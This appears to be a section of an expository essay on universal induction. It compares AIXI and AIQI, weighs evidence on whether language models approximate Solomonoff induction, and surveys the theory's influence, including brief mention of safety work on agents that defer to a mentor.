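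The main theorem is that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible policy's and stays there. AIXI has no such guarantee. In the earlier example of a locked door that may open at any time, AIXI eventually stops trying the door, while AIQI sometimes acts at random and so would eventually go through.

This guarantee, like the one for Thompson sampling, is of little use if the agent can fall into a trap. If one of two actions is always fatal and the agent chooses at random in 1 per cent of cycles, it will pick the fatal action after about 200 cycles on average. The proof also requires a grain of truth about the relation between AIQI's actions and its returns. A reflective oracle would supply it, but no real computer has one.

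Like AIXI, AIQI learns by universal induction, but it learns regularities about reward and does not predict observations. It could not predict, for example, what a barometer would show after a push on its needle. An agent can thus reach nearly the highest achievable reward in the long run without the kind of insight that AIXI has. Defenders of Hutter's view can still say that universal induction is sufficient for intelligence, but not that an agent has to understand its world in AIXI's sense to succeed in it.

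### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Like the networks trained on random programs, language models learn by reducing log loss, but their data come from people. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt could be a sign that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues argue that text, code and mathematics come from so many different processes that training on them amounts to training on a highly biased but approximately universal distribution.

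*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) rejects the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. "Shannon" refers to Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures statistical regularities such as how often symbols occur. The paper's main argument starts from the same equation as the argument for mixture predictors. A predictor minimises log loss by matching the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is. The loss itself does not give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. In the experiments with random programs, that weighting came from the data, and for a language model it would have to come from the training text. More computation brings the model closer to the distribution of that text but doesn't change the distribution.

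Zenil and colleagues also answer a proof by Wan and Mei that relates the training of language models to program length. Anyone can turn a language model into a program that prints a given text, by adding the compressed text and instructions for unpacking it. A better model makes this program shorter, which increases its weight in Solomonoff's sum. But the sum also includes every other program that prints the text, and the proof gives no reason to think that their share of the sum is negligible.

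The two sides agree on the mathematics up to this point. Zenil and colleagues accept that a trained network might implement something like Solomonoff induction, and deny only that reducing log loss guarantees it. Genewein and colleagues say that a network matches a Bayesian mixture only if it is large enough and perfectly trained. The two sides still disagree about how closely human text resembles the output of random programs, which nobody has measured.

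In one of their tests, Zenil and colleagues gave a method the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and had it predict the next 64. The sequences came from a list of 11,250 simple rules.

| Method | Bits predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on the 16 bits | 54.4% |
| Context-tree weighting | 53.8% |
| All rules that fit, shorter descriptions weighted more | 65.4% |
| All rules that fit, weighted equally | 74.8% |

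The methods that searched the list did better, but they had a large advantage because the list included the right rule. The transformer had only 16 bits of data, and Zenil and colleagues don't present it as a stand-in for a large language model. In the last two rows, weighting the rules by length, as Solomonoff's prior does, gave worse predictions than weighting them equally. A preference for short rules helps only when short rules are more likely to be correct. They weren't especially likely to be correct here, because the researchers had chosen ambiguous sequences in equal numbers from four families of rules.

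The second set of tests used 26 versions of publicly available language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Each had to continue sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The researchers compared each model's total log loss with that of a method that only counts how often each digit has occurred. By the log-loss bound for mixtures, a mixture that gives the counting method a weight of 0.10 can have a total log loss at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, higher than the counting method's on any sequence.

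All 26 models exceeded the 3.32-bit limit within 24 digits. On each model's worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. The limit is harsh, however, because it depends on a weight of 0.10 that the researchers chose. In Solomonoff's own predictor, the length of the counting method's program determines its weight, so a 10-bit program would allow a gap of about 10 bits.

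Whether the gap stops growing is more informative. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture predictor would, while three others kept falling further behind. This is good evidence that the other three did not behave like a mixture containing the counting method, at least over that length. The first three may or may not resemble Solomonoff's predictor, since many ordinary mixtures would also settle.

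In a third test, the researchers asked whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture over 177,591 simple rules. In 80 of 91 cases, they clearly could not. Solomonoff's predictor would also fail this test, because it includes programs outside that list. Zenil and colleagues warn that some of their results changed when they put spaces between the digits, and they limit their claims to models that read digits in this way.

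Language models provide similar evidence. Suppose a predictor is given tosses of a coin with unknown bias. If it follows Bayes' rule, its probability of heads now must equal its expected probability of heads after the next toss. Falck and others found that leading language models systematically break rules of this kind. Genewein and colleagues cite this work and attribute the result to the gap between a real model and the ideal. That is a fair reply, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since any departure from the ideal can be explained this way.

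### Is "approximate the ideal" useful advice?

Sterkenburg's objection, that any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's on some universal machine, also applies to trained networks. The objection holds because we can construct such a machine for any computable predictor, such as one that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The machine first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it generates data with the probabilities the predictor assigns, and if the bit is 1, it runs ordinary programs. This machine defines a legitimate universal prior. An approximation that has so far considered only the programs starting with 0 is identical to the original predictor.

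Genewein and colleagues consider the theorem about unequal instruction probabilities profoundly important because it lets developers favour useful programs without losing universality. But the guarantee holds for almost any choice of programs to favour, so developers can't use it to identify a good one. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a network's own inductive biases become important when data are finite, and they leave the theory of those biases to others.

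Defenders can reasonably reply that the theory makes testable predictions once researchers fix the language, the time limit and the data, as they do whenever they train a network to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. It correctly predicted that networks trained on context-tree data would match CTW, an algorithm their designers hadn't built in. It also predicts that for some tasks no suitable prompt exists. Suppose a network has learned to predict coins of every possible bias, and we want it to predict tosses of a coin that is equally likely to have a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads. No prompt made of tosses can achieve this, because a long one makes the network's predictions settle on a single bias.

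These successes support the theory of Bayesian mixtures in general. They would be the same for any set of hypotheses with any weights, so they don't test the preference for short programs or the inclusion of all computable patterns. The transfer experiment comes closer to testing these features of Solomonoff's prior, because universal training data should help with tasks that nobody had in mind. It found a small gain for transformers, which is encouraging at such a small scale. But it is the only result here that depends on these features, and other kinds of varied training data might have helped as much.

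### AIXI's influence on systems in use

AIXI has had little direct influence on the design of AI systems in use. Developers train language models to minimize log loss because this is a standard statistical method, also known as maximum likelihood, and it works. CTW dates from 1995, before AIXI existed. AIXI models its environment and plans, whereas most practical reinforcement learning systems learn values or policies directly from experience. Engineers had used this approach for decades before AIQI brought the theory closer to it.

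The theory has had more effect on how some researchers explain such systems. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and many of the researchers who describe language models as compressors or approximate Bayesian predictors, including Hutter, have worked there. Their account gives a good reason why a single training objective can produce many different abilities, but most of it came after engineers had shown that the objective worked.

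Safety researchers also use AIXI as a model. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs* (2026), for example, describes a pessimistic universal agent that hands control to a mentor depending on how much reward it expects. Suwandi calculated how prediction errors could change when such an agent gives up control, and how cautious its threshold must be to include every handover the ideal agent would make.

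The most direct practical proposal is to mix the output of random programs into the training data of large models. Grau-Moya and colleagues expect this to improve future systems, and Li and Teng's theorem gives some support, because it limits the error on any family of tasks that makes up a reasonable share of the training data. If adding this output made a leading model better at tasks unlike anything in the rest of its training data, that would be much stronger evidence for the universal prior than any match with CTW.
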